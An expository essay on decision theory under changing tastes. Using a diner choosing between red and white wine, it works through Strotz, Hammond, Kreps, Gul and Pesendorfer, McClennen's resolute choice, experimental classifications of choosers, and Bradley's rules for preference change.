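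Weights that depend on distance are harmless only if they have a particular form. Suppose a diner can have a glass worth 6 on Friday or a better one worth 8 on Saturday, and consider two ways of discounting:

| | On Thursday | On Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Each day of delay multiplies value by 0.8 | 4.8 against 5.12: wait | 6 against 6.4: wait |
| Any delay at all multiplies value by 0.7 | 4.2 against 5.6: wait | 6 against 5.6: drink now |

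Strotz proved that a chooser who reconsiders a plan will always still find it best only if they discount as in the top row, where the weight on a pleasure t days away is k^t for some constant k. The best plan spreads consumption so that a little more would add the same weighted utility on every date. For the plan to remain best, the relative weight of any two future dates must stay the same as both draw nearer. This happens only if each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

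Strotz suspected that most people are born with discounting more like the bottom row, and that parents and social pressure teach them to behave otherwise. He was less sure which self an adviser should side with. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", so comparing their interests raises the same problems as comparing the interests of different people. He suggested trusting people's decisions about dates that are all some way off. Mr. Smith in 1955 is as good a judge as anyone of how to divide money between the Mr. Smiths of 1960 and 1970, since neither option offers immediate enjoyment. This is sensible when the trouble is impatience, but it helps less with the diner's two wines, where the later self is no more impatient and just likes white better.

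### Hammond's potential addict

Peter Hammond extended the analysis in 1976 to changes of taste of any origin, including those that people bring on themselves. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, works through his illustration. A man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **a**: he takes the drug while it is harmless, then stops.
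- **b**: he becomes an addict.
- **c**: he never takes it.

At the start he prefers a to c and c to b. If he tries the drug, he can still choose between a and b, but by then he will prefer b. A naive man starts, intending to stop, and ends up with b. A sophisticated man sees that a is out of reach, compares b with c, and never starts. (A resolute man would start and then stop.)

The diner in the taste-shift case has the same pattern of preferences. Free red is a, white is b, and red with the fee is c.

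Hammond calls such people's choices "coherent" if they correspond to a single preference relation. His main result, as given in his abstract on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, is that under certain special assumptions, naive choice and sophisticated choice are each coherent if and only if the two agree, which happens exactly when tastes are "essentially consistent".

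Tastes can change and still be essentially consistent. In a passage that Lotito quotes, Hammond says the trouble arises when preferences are "reversed over time" and, "had the reversal been anticipated, quite a different option" might have been chosen. On this description, a reversal is essential if foreseeing it would have led to a different choice, and tastes are essentially consistent if they contain no such reversal.

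It may be surprising that the sophisticated diner, who sees everything coming, turns out to be incoherent too. To see why, remove one outcome at a time from the diner's tree:

- Without red for a fee, the diner leaves the order open and then chooses white over free red.
- Without white, the diner chooses free red over red with the fee.
- Without free red, the diner chooses red with the fee over white, by 7.5 to 6.

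These choices form a cycle, like Alex's choices between pairs of the three computers. Naive and sophisticated diners make the same choice from each pair, so no ranking can explain either diner's choices, whatever that diner picks when all three outcomes are possible.

If the fee rises to 3, red with the fee is worth only 5 to the earlier self. When free red is unavailable, the diner now chooses white over red with the fee, so the choices no longer form a circle. Both kinds of diner leave the order open and drink white, as if they had always ranked white first, free red second and red with the fee last. The later change of taste is as large as before, but foreseeing it makes no difference to what they choose. If the restaurant instead rewards early orders, so that red ordered in advance is worth 8.5, both kinds of diner order ahead, and one ranking again explains their choices.

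In a tree of this shape, then, a reversal makes choices incoherent when the earlier self ranks some available outcome between the two whose order is reversed. For the diner, red with any fee between 0 and 2 is such an outcome. At a fee of exactly 2, the earlier self is indifferent between paying for red and drinking white, so a general theorem needs an assumption about ties.

A sophisticated diner could reply that only the branches they would actually follow should count as available, which rules out free red. Someone who holds this view can accept Hammond's theorem without seeing it as a criticism of their choices, but they can't describe their behaviour by a ranking of wines and fees alone.

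### Changing tastes that look like fixed ones

Someone who keeps revising their plans can still be coherent in Hammond's sense. In 1968, Robert Pollak found examples in which naive and sophisticated choices agree even though tastes change. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) shows that a single unchanging utility function can explain the behaviour in some of these cases.

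Suppose the diner has 120 to spend on three dinners. Each doubling of the spending on a dinner adds the same amount of enjoyment, so utility is logarithmic. The diner always gives later dinners half the weight of the current one. Before the first dinner, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the best plan is to spend 60, 30 and 30. After the first dinner, the weights on the other two are 1 and 0.5, so the diner divides the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. A naive diner therefore spends 60, 40 and 20.

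A sophisticated diner knows that the later self will split whatever remains two to one. But with logarithmic utility, this doesn't change how much the diner should leave. To maximize the earlier utility, the diner again spends 60 on the first dinner, and the later self then spends 40 and 20. Someone with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would spend the same amounts and never revise the plan.

This agreement depends on how enjoyment rises with spending. If enjoyment of a dinner rises with the square root of spending instead, the naive diner spends 80, 32 and 8. The sophisticated diner spends about 83, 30 and 7, so foresight doesn't always make people thriftier. This diner spends slightly more at the first dinner because the later self will divide the remainder badly by the earlier self's standards.

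In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) found two conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice always agree and a fixed utility function represents the common result. They consider a person who divides income among consumption in three periods, c1, c2 and c3, and whose tastes change after the first period.

One condition is that consumption in the first period acts as a multiplier on consumption in the other two. The earlier and later utilities are

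U1 = f1(g(c1)·c2, g(c1)·c3) and U2 = f2(g(c1)·c2, g(c1)·c3).

The function f may change, but the multiplier g must stay the same. The fixed utility that represents the person's behaviour is then f2(g(c1)·c2, g(c1)·c3), which uses the later self's f throughout. The logarithmic diner is an example, with g(c1) equal to c1. People who meet this condition can decide how much to consume in the first period without knowing later prices or their own later tastes.

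The other condition is that the last period's consumption has a constant value per unit:

U1 = f(c1) + g1(c2) + c3 and U2 = g2(c2) + c3.

Here the taste for c2 may change, and the fixed utility is f(c1) + g2(c2) + c3. For example, suppose the earlier utility is 40 ln c1 + 20 ln c2 + c3, and the 20 becomes 30 after the first period. With 120 to spend and all prices equal to 1, the person plans to consume 40, 20 and 60 in the three periods but actually consumes 40, 30 and 50. The extra 10 in the second period comes entirely out of the third, so a person who had foreseen the change would still have consumed 40 in the first.

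Under both conditions, the part of the person's taste that will change does not affect the choice they make before it changes. Selden and Wei left open whether other forms of utility would work. They also conjectured, but could not prove, that in their setting a fixed utility can represent naive or sophisticated behaviour exactly when the two agree. The conjecture resembles Hammond's result but applies to spending under a budget.

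An observer of the logarithmic diner couldn't tell that anything had changed. Donaldson and Selden concluded that, without strong restrictions on the preferences a person might have, purchase data can neither confirm nor refute a change of taste. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) identifies a related obstacle, which is that an abandoned plan can't be observed from a person's actions.

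But if the diner can buy commitment, changing tastes no longer lead to the same choices as fixed ones. Before the first dinner, the logarithmic diner would give up about 3.5 of the 120 to guarantee that the other two dinners were equal. A person with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would give up nothing for that guarantee. Selden and Wei's fixed utility describes what people do when they can only spend or save, but that is no reason for the earlier self to be content with the result.

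### A future taste as an unknown fact

In each of these cases, the earlier self judges the outcome by its own tastes. In 1979, the economist David Kreps developed a different approach, which suits someone who doesn't know what they will like and wants to be prepared.

Kreps considered preferences between menus, where a person picks a menu now and an item from it later. In his model, a menu is worth the expected value of the best item on it, given each taste that the person might turn out to have:

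value of menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × value of the best item by that taste).

Suppose the diner thinks there is a 50% chance that their taste will shift towards white. If it does, white will be worth 8 and red 6. If it doesn't, red will be worth 8 and white 6. A restaurant that serves only red is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, and so is one that serves only white. A restaurant that serves both is worth 8, because the diner will get their favourite either way. The longer menu is better than either shorter one, which could not happen if the diner were sure of their later taste.

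According to Kreps's theorem, set out in University of Helsinki lecture slides on dynamic choice, a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the person never prefers a menu to a longer one that includes everything on it. Second, if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that includes the original doesn't improve that one either. For instance, if adding rosé to a wine list with only red doesn't improve the list, adding rosé to a list with red and white doesn't either.

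Kreps's formula has the same structure as the value of waiting for the waiter's announcement, with possible tastes in place of possible dishes and discovering one's taste in place of hearing the announcement. A diner who adopts the formula and one who judges everything by today's taste will both drink white if the shift in taste happens and red if it doesn't.

| Chance of the shift | Kreps's diner: leave the order open | Kreps's diner: pay to order red | Today's-taste diner: leave the order open | Today's-taste diner: pay to order red |
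|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

Kreps's diner never pays to order ahead, while the other diner pays whenever the chance of a shift in taste is above 25%. When the shift is certain, Kreps's diner already prefers white to red by 8 to 6, so there is no later reversal to foresee.

If the present self already values what the later self will like, a change of taste does no more harm to coherence than learning which dish the wine will accompany. Each full outcome then includes the drinker's taste at the time, and the ranking of full outcomes never changes. The Bayesian results about averaging, consistency and free information therefore still hold.

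The formula doesn't require people to value their later tastes in this way, and it would be odd to do so in every case. Someone who wants to enjoy dinner has a good reason to defer to the tastes they will have when they eat it, but Hammond's potential addict has no such reason to defer to the tastes they would have once addicted. Both can predict their later preferences perfectly well, so better forecasting won't settle which of them should defer to those preferences.

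Deferring also requires a common scale, so that the diner's 8 for white after the shift means the same as the 8 for red without it. Preferences between menus can't establish this, because doubling all the utilities of one possible taste has the same effect on these preferences as doubling its probability relative to the others. Someone desperate to keep white on the menu may think the shift is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would matter a great deal.

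Uncertainty about tastes may explain why people don't commit themselves more often. Strotz thought so, and considered people's willingness to pay for a wider range of future options "of overwhelming importance". In the table, even the diner who judges by today's taste keeps the order open if a change in taste is unlikely enough.

### Why some people want a shorter menu

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer also study preferences between menus, but the people in their models can prefer fewer options. For the diner who is certain of the shift and judges by today's taste, a red-only menu is worth 8, while a white-only menu and a menu with both are each worth 6. From this ranking alone, an observer can infer that the diner expects to order white from the menu with both.

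The main axiom in Gul and Pesendorfer's 2005 paper is that when two menus are combined, the result must be exactly as good as one of them. This rules out Kreps's undecided diner, who valued the two short menus at 7 and the combined one at 8. It permits the diner who would pay to have white taken off the list. With two more axioms, an economist can identify Strotz's consistent planner from choices made at a single time, without guessing what people expect of themselves.

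Gul and Pesendorfer then question whether such a person's tastes change at all. They propose that the person might have one ranking throughout, which covers the menu as well as the item chosen from it. In the diner's case it would run:

1. Red from a menu with only red.
2. White from a menu with both.
3. Red from a menu with both.

At the table with the full menu, this diner orders white and doesn't regret it, because resisting white would be worse. But even then, the diner would agree that the red-only restaurant would have been better. On this interpretation, white is a temptation, and the earlier and later selves agree.

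Their 2001 model puts a number on temptation. Each item x has an ordinary value u(x) and a temptation value v(x), and a menu is worth

the highest u(x) + v(x) on the menu, minus the highest v(x) on the menu.

Suppose u is 8 for red and 6 for white, and only white is tempting. If its temptation value is 3, the diner orders white, since 6 + 3 is more than 8, and the full menu is worth 9 − 3 = 6. If the temptation value is 1, the diner orders red, but the full menu is worth 8 − 1 = 7 because resisting white lowers its value by 1. This diner will pay 0.5 for a menu without white, even though they would order red from either menu. In Strotz's model, people pay to commit only if they would otherwise do something that they now want to prevent.

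Gul and Pesendorfer later extended the model to an infinite horizon to try to reconcile experiments on impatience with dynamically consistent preferences. This appeals to economists because, if all of a person's selves agree, a policy that helps one of them helps them all, and economists no longer need to treat the person as Strotz's infinity of individuals.

Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the observed choices are consistent with both changing preferences and temptation, so the evidence can't show that preferences haven't changed. They also prove that no finite set of data could distinguish Strotz's planner from a suitably chosen person with self-control costs. Temptation is a natural description of someone who hides the cigarettes and is later glad of it. It is a less natural description of a diner whose palate has changed, and who sits in the red-only restaurant wishing that the earlier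 self had left the order alone. Calling white a temptation in that case assumes that the earlier self was right.

### Tastes that depend on the past

Some changes of taste depend on what a person has already done. A diner who drank red wine last night may want white tonight, and may know this well in advance. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies people whose attitudes to time and risk depend on everything that has happened to them and everything they have consumed.

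Haskell uses one axiom to keep such people's choices consistent. Suppose two plans begin with the same consumption today and, whatever happens next, the person will then think the first plan's continuation at least as good as the second's. The person must then think the first plan at least as good now. If drinking red on Monday will make a diner tired of it, then "red on Monday, white on Tuesday" should already look better on Monday than "red on both days", other things being equal. Tastes can vary to any degree from one history to another, provided that the person's present ranking of plans respects the tastes they will have when carrying out those plans. Like Kreps's diner, these people defer to their later tastes, but here their own choices help to determine those tastes.

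Planning with a full history is hard work because the number of possible histories soon becomes enormous. Haskell shows how to reduce that number by treating two histories as the same if they lead to the same current circumstances, leave the person indifferent between living through one or the other whenever the same plan follows both, and continue to do so after any shared next step. The diner might need to remember only what they drank yesterday. Under further conditions, this memory splits into one part for beliefs, which would hold what the waiter said last week, and another for tastes, which would hold last night's wine.

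Separating changes of taste from the effects of new information isn't always possible, and an outsider will often find it hard. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, consider studies that ask people for their preferences once in advance and again later, when they may have learned something relevant. They show that for single-peaked preferences, where people like options less the further they are from a favourite, the data can rule out a time-consistent expected-utility maximizer only if the person was certain to switch whatever they learned. Such a switch would be evidence because of the averaging property, but an occasional switch from red wine to white proves little, since the diner may have heard about the fish.

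### Choosing what to learn before tastes change

A foreseen change of taste can also make information unwelcome. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) models a researcher who decides what to investigate and a decision-maker who acts on the findings, whose preferences may differ from the researcher's. In an extension, the two are the same person before and after a change of preferences.

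The researcher in this model wants the final decision to match a target that depends on unknown facts, and the researcher's loss is the square of the gap between the two. Suppose there is one unknown quantity, and for each unit by which it differs from its expected value, the researcher wants the decision to move by 2 but the decision-maker will move it by 5. If the quantity is one unit above its expected value, an informed decision misses the researcher's target by 3, for a loss of 9. An uninformed decision does not move, so it misses by 2, for a loss of 4. The researcher therefore prefers not to find out. With one unknown quantity, this happens whenever the decision-maker's response is more than twice what the researcher would want.

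The same thing can happen to the diner who doesn't know the dish. With the original table of values, a diner with fixed tastes can safely ignore the waiter who is right only 60% of the time. But suppose the diner foresees coming to loathe red with fish before ordering, so that its value will fall from 2 to −4. The later self would still order red without any news, but would order white on hearing "fish". By the earlier self's values, following this waiter is worth 7.0, while ordering red regardless is worth 7.6.

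A sophisticated diner therefore won't ask the waiter, and would give up as much as 0.6 to avoid overhearing him. The diner makes no mistakes about probability, and free information is harmful here only because the diner's preferences change between receiving it and acting on it.

A naive diner asks, expecting a utility of 7.6, but gets 7.0 by the values they held when they asked. But by their later values, asking raises the expected utility of dinner from 5.8 to 6.28. Benkert and colleagues also find that naivety about one's future preferences can be an advantage.

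## The view that a chooser should carry out the plan already made

The sophisticated diner in the taste-shift case pays 0.5 for red wine that a resolute diner gets at no extra charge. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can be resolute and keep the 0.5.

### McClennen's case

McClennen developed this view for people who don't go by expected utility, whose tastes need not change at all. In one of his examples, which Lotito works through, a person can play now or wait:

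- **Play now:** a 34% chance of $2,401, and otherwise $1.
- **Wait:** a 34% chance of reaching a second choice, and otherwise nothing. The second choice is between $2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500.

Someone who waits, planning to gamble, has a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. Suppose they like this prospect best, perhaps because 33% and 34% feel about the same. But when they reach the second choice, they prefer the certain $2,400.

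The naive chooser waits and then takes the $2,400 if the chance comes. This gives a 34% chance of $2,400, which pays a dollar less than playing now, whatever happens. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and plays now. The resolute chooser waits and gambles as planned, and is the only one to get the prospect ranked highest at the start.

McClennen described each way of choosing by the condition that it gives up:

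| | Keeps to the plan adopted | Ranks plans as if one choice at the start settled everything | Chooses at each point as if starting afresh there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is a strong form of separability, the principle that after a chooser learns something, only outcomes that are still possible affect how they rank the options. McClennen's version also excludes any influence from the chooser's own earlier choices. A resolute diner violates this version by asking for red, because a diner who had just walked in with the same tastes would order white.

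To justify this, McClennen treated a person's successive selves as partners. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes him on "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". In sophisticated choice, each self does what suits it and the earlier ones adjust, which is what game theory recommends to players who can't cooperate. In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) reports that McClennen thought resoluteness was feasible if the earlier and later selves could both expect to benefit from it. The selves need a "community of interests", but they don't have to be one continuing self in any deeper sense.

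### What each self gains

Suppose the diner's later self dislikes the fee as much as the earlier self does. The possible results are then:

| | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute diner: free red | 8 | 6 |
| Sophisticated diner: red with the fee | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Naive diner: white | 6 | 8 |

Both selves prefer the resolute diner's result to the sophisticated diner's, so McClennen could say that resoluteness is better by the agent's own standards without deciding which self has better taste in wine. As Rabinowicz notes, McClennen accepted that foresight protects sophisticated choosers from an ordinary money pump, so he doesn't object to them on that ground. But Etchart-Vincent regards paying to commit oneself as a subtler money pump, since a resolute person could get the same outcome without paying.

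The case for carrying out the plan is much clearer from the earlier self's standpoint than from the later self's. At the table, nobody can charge the fee any more, and the later self is choosing between red, worth 6, and white, worth 8. It has already gained by avoiding the fee, and would now lose 2 by keeping the bargain and choosing red.

The mutual gain also depends on the size of the fee. If the fee were 3, a sophisticated diner would refuse to pay it and end up with white, the later self's favourite. Resolving on red would then raise the earlier self's result from 6 to 8 but lower the later self's from 8 to 6, so the later self would have no reason to cooperate. McClennen's argument from cooperation therefore supports the resolute diner only when the fee is between 0 and 2, the same range in which the sophisticated diner's choices are incoherent by Hammond's standard.

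### Gauthier's argument and the toxin

The philosopher David Gauthier also defended resoluteness, using an argument about ways of deliberating. The argument is easiest to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you can keep it even if you don't drink.

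Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking would bring only the illness. If you can see at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to sincerely intend to, and without that intention you don't get the money.

Gauthier answers that being rational means acting on the way of deliberating that best serves your concerns, even if it doesn't always lead you to the act that best serves them. People who carry out plans they did well to adopt get the million, unlike people who reconsider everything on the day. Gauthier therefore concluded that someone who had made this plan would be rationally required to drink.

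The Encyclopedia entry also attributes this argument to McClennen, but the argument differs from his one about partners. It uses a single set of concerns to compare ways of deliberating, which works in the toxin case because the person wants the money and dislikes the illness throughout. In the taste-shift case, the answer depends on whose concerns we use. Resoluteness does best by the earlier self's ranking, with a result of 8, but naive choice does best by the later self's. McClennen's partnership argument doesn't require choosing between these rankings, though it covers fewer cases because both selves must gain.

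Many people find it absurd to say that rationality requires drinking the toxin. An example of Derek Parfit's, also in the Encyclopedia entry, suggests what may be wrong with the argument for drinking it. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. The fact that taking the drug was sensible doesn't make his ravings sensible. Likewise, it might be beneficial to be someone who would drink the toxin even if drinking it is foolish. Gauthier could reply that the drugged man has stopped deliberating, whereas the resolute person deliberates throughout. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain what the resolute person would gain by drinking.

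Resoluteness is more attractive when all the later selves want to avoid the same bad ending. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can permanently move up one setting for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, but he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. Philosophers widely agree that he should stop somewhere, but Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that he doesn't need a plan for where to stop, as long as he stops in good time.

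### What reason does the later self have?

Future dinners can give the diner a reason at the table to keep to the plan. Etchart-Vincent describes the psychologist George Ainslie's idea of private rules, which people keep because a single violation would set a precedent. Suppose that the diner's taste shifts the same way every week, and that breaking the plan tonight would lead the diner to pay the fee at every later dinner. White tonight would be worth 2 more to the later self, but each future dinner would be worth 0.5 less. If the diner cares equally about all the dinners, keeping the rule is better only if more than four dinners will follow tonight's.

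Such rules may explain much of what we call willpower. But a diner who keeps the plan for this reason is weighing future consequences, as a sophisticated chooser would. The rule gives no reason to drink red at the last dinner, and a diner who foresees this may doubt that they will follow the rule at the second-to-last dinner.

If there is only one dinner, it matters whether resolve overrides the later preference or changes it. As Lotito presents McClennen's view, resolve overrides the preference, which may take considerable effort. The philosopher Jon Elster was pessimistic about such resolve, and Etchart-Vincent compares the difficulty to that of falling asleep by deciding to. Michael Bratman once held that rationality sometimes requires acting against one's current preferences, but he has since suggested that the rational pressure may be to change those preferences instead. In the economist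 Mark Machina's view, no effort is needed, because a person's later preferences still depend on the risks that person has run.

If resolving on red would make the diner want red at the table, the diner has no contrary preference to override. A sophisticated diner who knew this would also leave the order open.

### Rabinowicz's wise chooser

Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, built an alternative on this possibility. He understood resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to a plan after adopting it, and argued against McClennen and Machina that this is compatible with foresight. The two seem to conflict only because each side makes an assumption that he rejected:

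- Defenders of sophisticated choice assume separability, which means that adopting a plan can't affect what the person will later prefer.
- Defenders of resolute choice assume that a plan carried out in steps is equivalent to a single choice made at the start, which ignores the possibility that the person will not follow through.

Rabinowicz called his alternative "wise choice". A wise chooser predicts their later behaviour, including how having made a plan will affect it. In a Swedish article, Rabinowicz (1995) described wise choice as combining foresight with a greater or lesser ability to adapt.

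For the diner, the ability to adapt could be measured by how much a resolution to drink red would raise the later self's value for red. If it would add 3, red would be worth 9 at the table against 8 for white, so a wise diner leaves the order open. If it would add only 1, white would still win, so a wise diner pays the fee. A diner who thinks the resolution will work with probability q can compare the two options by the earlier self's values. Leaving the order open is then worth 8q + 6(1 − q), which is more than the 7.5 from paying the fee only if q is above 0.75.

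McClennen's position leaves less room for this kind of calculation. On Etchart-Vincent's reading, once the selves see that resoluteness is their best joint strategy, their shared desire to carry it out is enough to ensure that they do. McClennen could add that someone who gives a resolution a 70% chance of working has already failed to resolve. He would have a point, since people who constantly calculate the odds of giving in probably do give in more often. But a diner who has broken the last ten resolutions has good evidence that the eleventh will fail too, and ignoring it would be reckless when the fee is only 0.5. Rabinowicz's view seems better here because it lets a person rely on resolve in some cases and pay for protection in others.

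### Plans made in ignorance, and plans one now thinks mistaken

Lotito explains that resolute choice requires people to carry out their original plan only in the absence of new information or involuntary error. In the learning case, suppose the diner resolves to order red wine, not expecting any announcement, and the waiter then announces fish. The diner can order white and still be resolute, though a better plan would have included what to order if the waiter announced fish.

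It is less clear what the diner should do if they did not foresee their change of taste. A resolute person in McClennen's sense knows that they will be inclined to abandon the plan and resolves in advance not to. Someone who never imagined liking white intends to drink red but has not resolved to drink it even if they come to prefer white, so their earlier and later selves have made no bargain for the later self to honour.

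The worst cases for the view are plans that people made under a taste they now regard as mistaken. In a reversal of Hammond's potential addict example, an addicted man plans to go on taking the drug but later wants to stop. McClennen wrote that a resolute person treats the initial evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future". Taken literally, this means the man should carry on. Under McClennen's requirement of mutual benefit, he need not, because he gains nothing by continuing once he wants to stop. The two ideas agree in the taste-shift case while the fee is low, but they disagree here, and the requirement of mutual benefit is much more plausible.

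Bratman's planning theory uses a different test, based on whether the person will regret a change of plan when the plan ends or at suitable stages along the way. People should generally avoid changes they will regret. The worker who keeps postponing her retirement savings will regret it, so she should keep to her plan. A diner whose new taste for white wine lasts beyond dinner has no reason to regret switching. If the taste lasts only as long as the meal, the diner may well regret switching, and there is a stronger case for keeping to the plan to drink red. Because Bratman's test gives weight to a later judgment instead of the one that produced the plan, it can support a change of mind.

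### Which kind of chooser people are

Economists have tried to estimate how many people are naive, sophisticated or resolute. Their experiments use gambles, so the three types choose differently only if their preferences depart from expected utility.

In their York experiment, Hey and Lotito fitted statistical models of each type to every student's 24 responses, and classified 25 of the 50 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 who clearly departed from expected utility, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. Hey and Lotito were surprised by the number of resolute students, and suggested that the 15 minutes allowed for studying each set of trees had helped students form a strategy and see the advantage of keeping to it.

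Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 71 people in Rome a simpler task. Each person divided €40 between left and right, and a random draw then picked a side. The person lost the money on the other side and divided what remained between left and right again before a final draw. The task had 27 versions, with different known probabilities.

The three types of people can bet differently in this task. Suppose left has a 60% chance in every draw. With certain attitudes to risk, a resolute person and a naive person both start by putting €25.55 on left. If left comes up, the resolute person puts €18.33 of this on left again, as planned, while the naive person now prefers to split the €25.55 evenly. A sophisticated person with the same attitudes foresees splitting the money evenly later, so they put only €20 on left at the start.

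In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues adapted the task for students in Bari and hid the probabilities, which the students had to estimate from a display of squares that kept switching between two colours. One group of 58 had a chance of winning real money and another group of 58 did not. The table shows the type that best fitted each person, with naive and myopic choosers in one category. Myopic choosers treat each decision as if it were the last.

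| Experiment | Resolute | Sophisticated | Naive or myopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, 50 people | 20 | 5 | 25 | not a separate type |
| Rome, 71 people | 39 | 16 | 16 | not a separate type |
| Bari, 58 people, real money | 21 | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| Bari, 58 people, no real money | 14 | 0 | 5 | 39 |

Georgalos (2016), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, found quite different results. People divided money among three colours of ball, which they could see swirling in a transparent box but couldn't count. They then learned that one colour had not come up and divided the remaining money between the other two. Across 60 such problems, the choices of about half the participants fitted expected utility with Bayesian updating. Most of the others were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute.

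These proportions may depend heavily on the task and on the statistical model. In the Rome experiment, no type fitted significantly better than all the others for 35 of the 71 people. Resolute behaviour in the laboratory also may not require any effort of will. As Machina suggests, someone who still takes account of the risk they ran in the first draw might be happy to carry out the plan at the second. The experiments record what people chose, and can't show whether they were resisting a wish to choose differently. No one's tastes changed in the experiments either, so the results are weak grounds for concluding that a third or a half of diners would drink the red.

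Over longer periods, people seem less likely to follow their plans. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* compares plans with later decisions in brokerage records and in experiments. People typically plan to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but then they stop early after gains and continue after losses. More people accept a risk when they can commit to their initial strategy, which suggests that some doubt they would otherwise follow it.

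### Coherence without limits on changing tastes

A diner who manages to be resolute makes coherent choices in Hammond's sense, because the earlier self's ranking explains all of them. This holds whatever the later self's ranking is, so a resolute diner who came to loathe red, or changed favourites with every course, would still drink red. McClennen's requirement that both selves benefit limits which resolutions are worth making, but it doesn't rule out any change of taste. Unlike Bayesians, who secure coherence by restricting how preferences can change over time, resolute choosers secure it by limiting how much their new preferences can affect what they do.

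What a resolute person chooses then depends heavily on when they make the plan. Suppose the diner prefers white on Monday and red on Tuesday, and will prefer white again at dinner on Wednesday. A resolute diner who planned on Monday will drink white, and one who planned on Tuesday will drink red. Both diners are coherent, and resoluteness gives no reason to think either day was a better time to plan. Resoluteness also makes no distinction between a change in taste that developed over twenty years and one that a hypnotist caused that afternoon.

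## The view that tastes may change by rules of their own

A resolute diner overrules every change of taste at the table. Other philosophers think that tastes can change as reasonably as beliefs do, and that such changes have rules of their own. The rules leave open which wine a person likes, but once one preference changes, they determine what else has to change with it, much as conditionalization determines how a diner who hears "fish" should adjust their other beliefs about the evening. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, worked out one such set of rules in detail. He treats a change of preference as making up one's mind, not as the mechanical output of fixed desires and new information.

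### Whether fundamental preferences change at all

A preference is fundamental if it does not rest on another preference together with a belief. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* gives the example of someone who prefers the left-hand lottery ticket because they have learned that it is the winner. That preference rests on a belief about the ticket and on wanting to win, which may itself be fundamental.

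Some philosophers doubt that any preference is fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli report Bradley's point that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the chain of supporting preferences has to stop somewhere, because a finite mind can't store an endless chain and a circular one would justify nothing. They add that news can change a preference without being a reason for the change. A sociable person may lose all taste for parties after reading of a death in a letter that contains no evidence about parties. So a preference can respond to news and still be fundamental.

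In 1977, Gary Becker and George Stigler defended Becker's hypothesis of fixed tastes against apparent counterexamples. On their account, a heroin addict has always wanted euphoria, but past use has made it more costly to produce. Likewise, people who stopped wearing shoulder pads after the 1980s had always wanted social distinction, which shoulder pads no longer provided.

Strohmaier and Messerli answer that heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if all the fundamental ones stayed the same. This won't persuade the many economists who use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices. Their other answer, which has wider appeal, is that the apparently simple theory of fixed tastes needs a hidden good, such as euphoria, to explain each awkward case, along with assumptions about how people produce it. These additions can be as ad hoc as the change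 of taste they replace.

A fixed desire for enjoyment can't explain the taste-shift case, because, as we saw, a diner who wanted only that would already prefer white.

### Bradley's three models

Bradley uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of it would be. News of something already certain is worth zero. To put the diner's values on this scale, suppose the diner thinks they are equally likely to order either wine, whichever dish the kitchen serves. The expected value of the evening is then 6.4 on the original scale, and subtracting 6.4 from every value gives:

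| | Meat (chance 0.7) | Fish (chance 0.3) | Dish unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.6 | −4.4 | 1.2 |
| White | −2.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Wine unknown | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0 |

Bradley's simplest model is conditioning on a fact. When a person becomes certain of E and learns nothing else, their new desirability for any X is their old desirability for X given E:

V(X given E) = V(X and E) − V(E).

After the waiter announces fish, white is worth 1.6 − (−1.4) = 3 and red is worth −4.4 − (−1.4) = −3. White is better by 6, as on the original scale. Subtracting V(E) removes the disappointment of hearing "fish", which is the same whichever wine the diner drinks.

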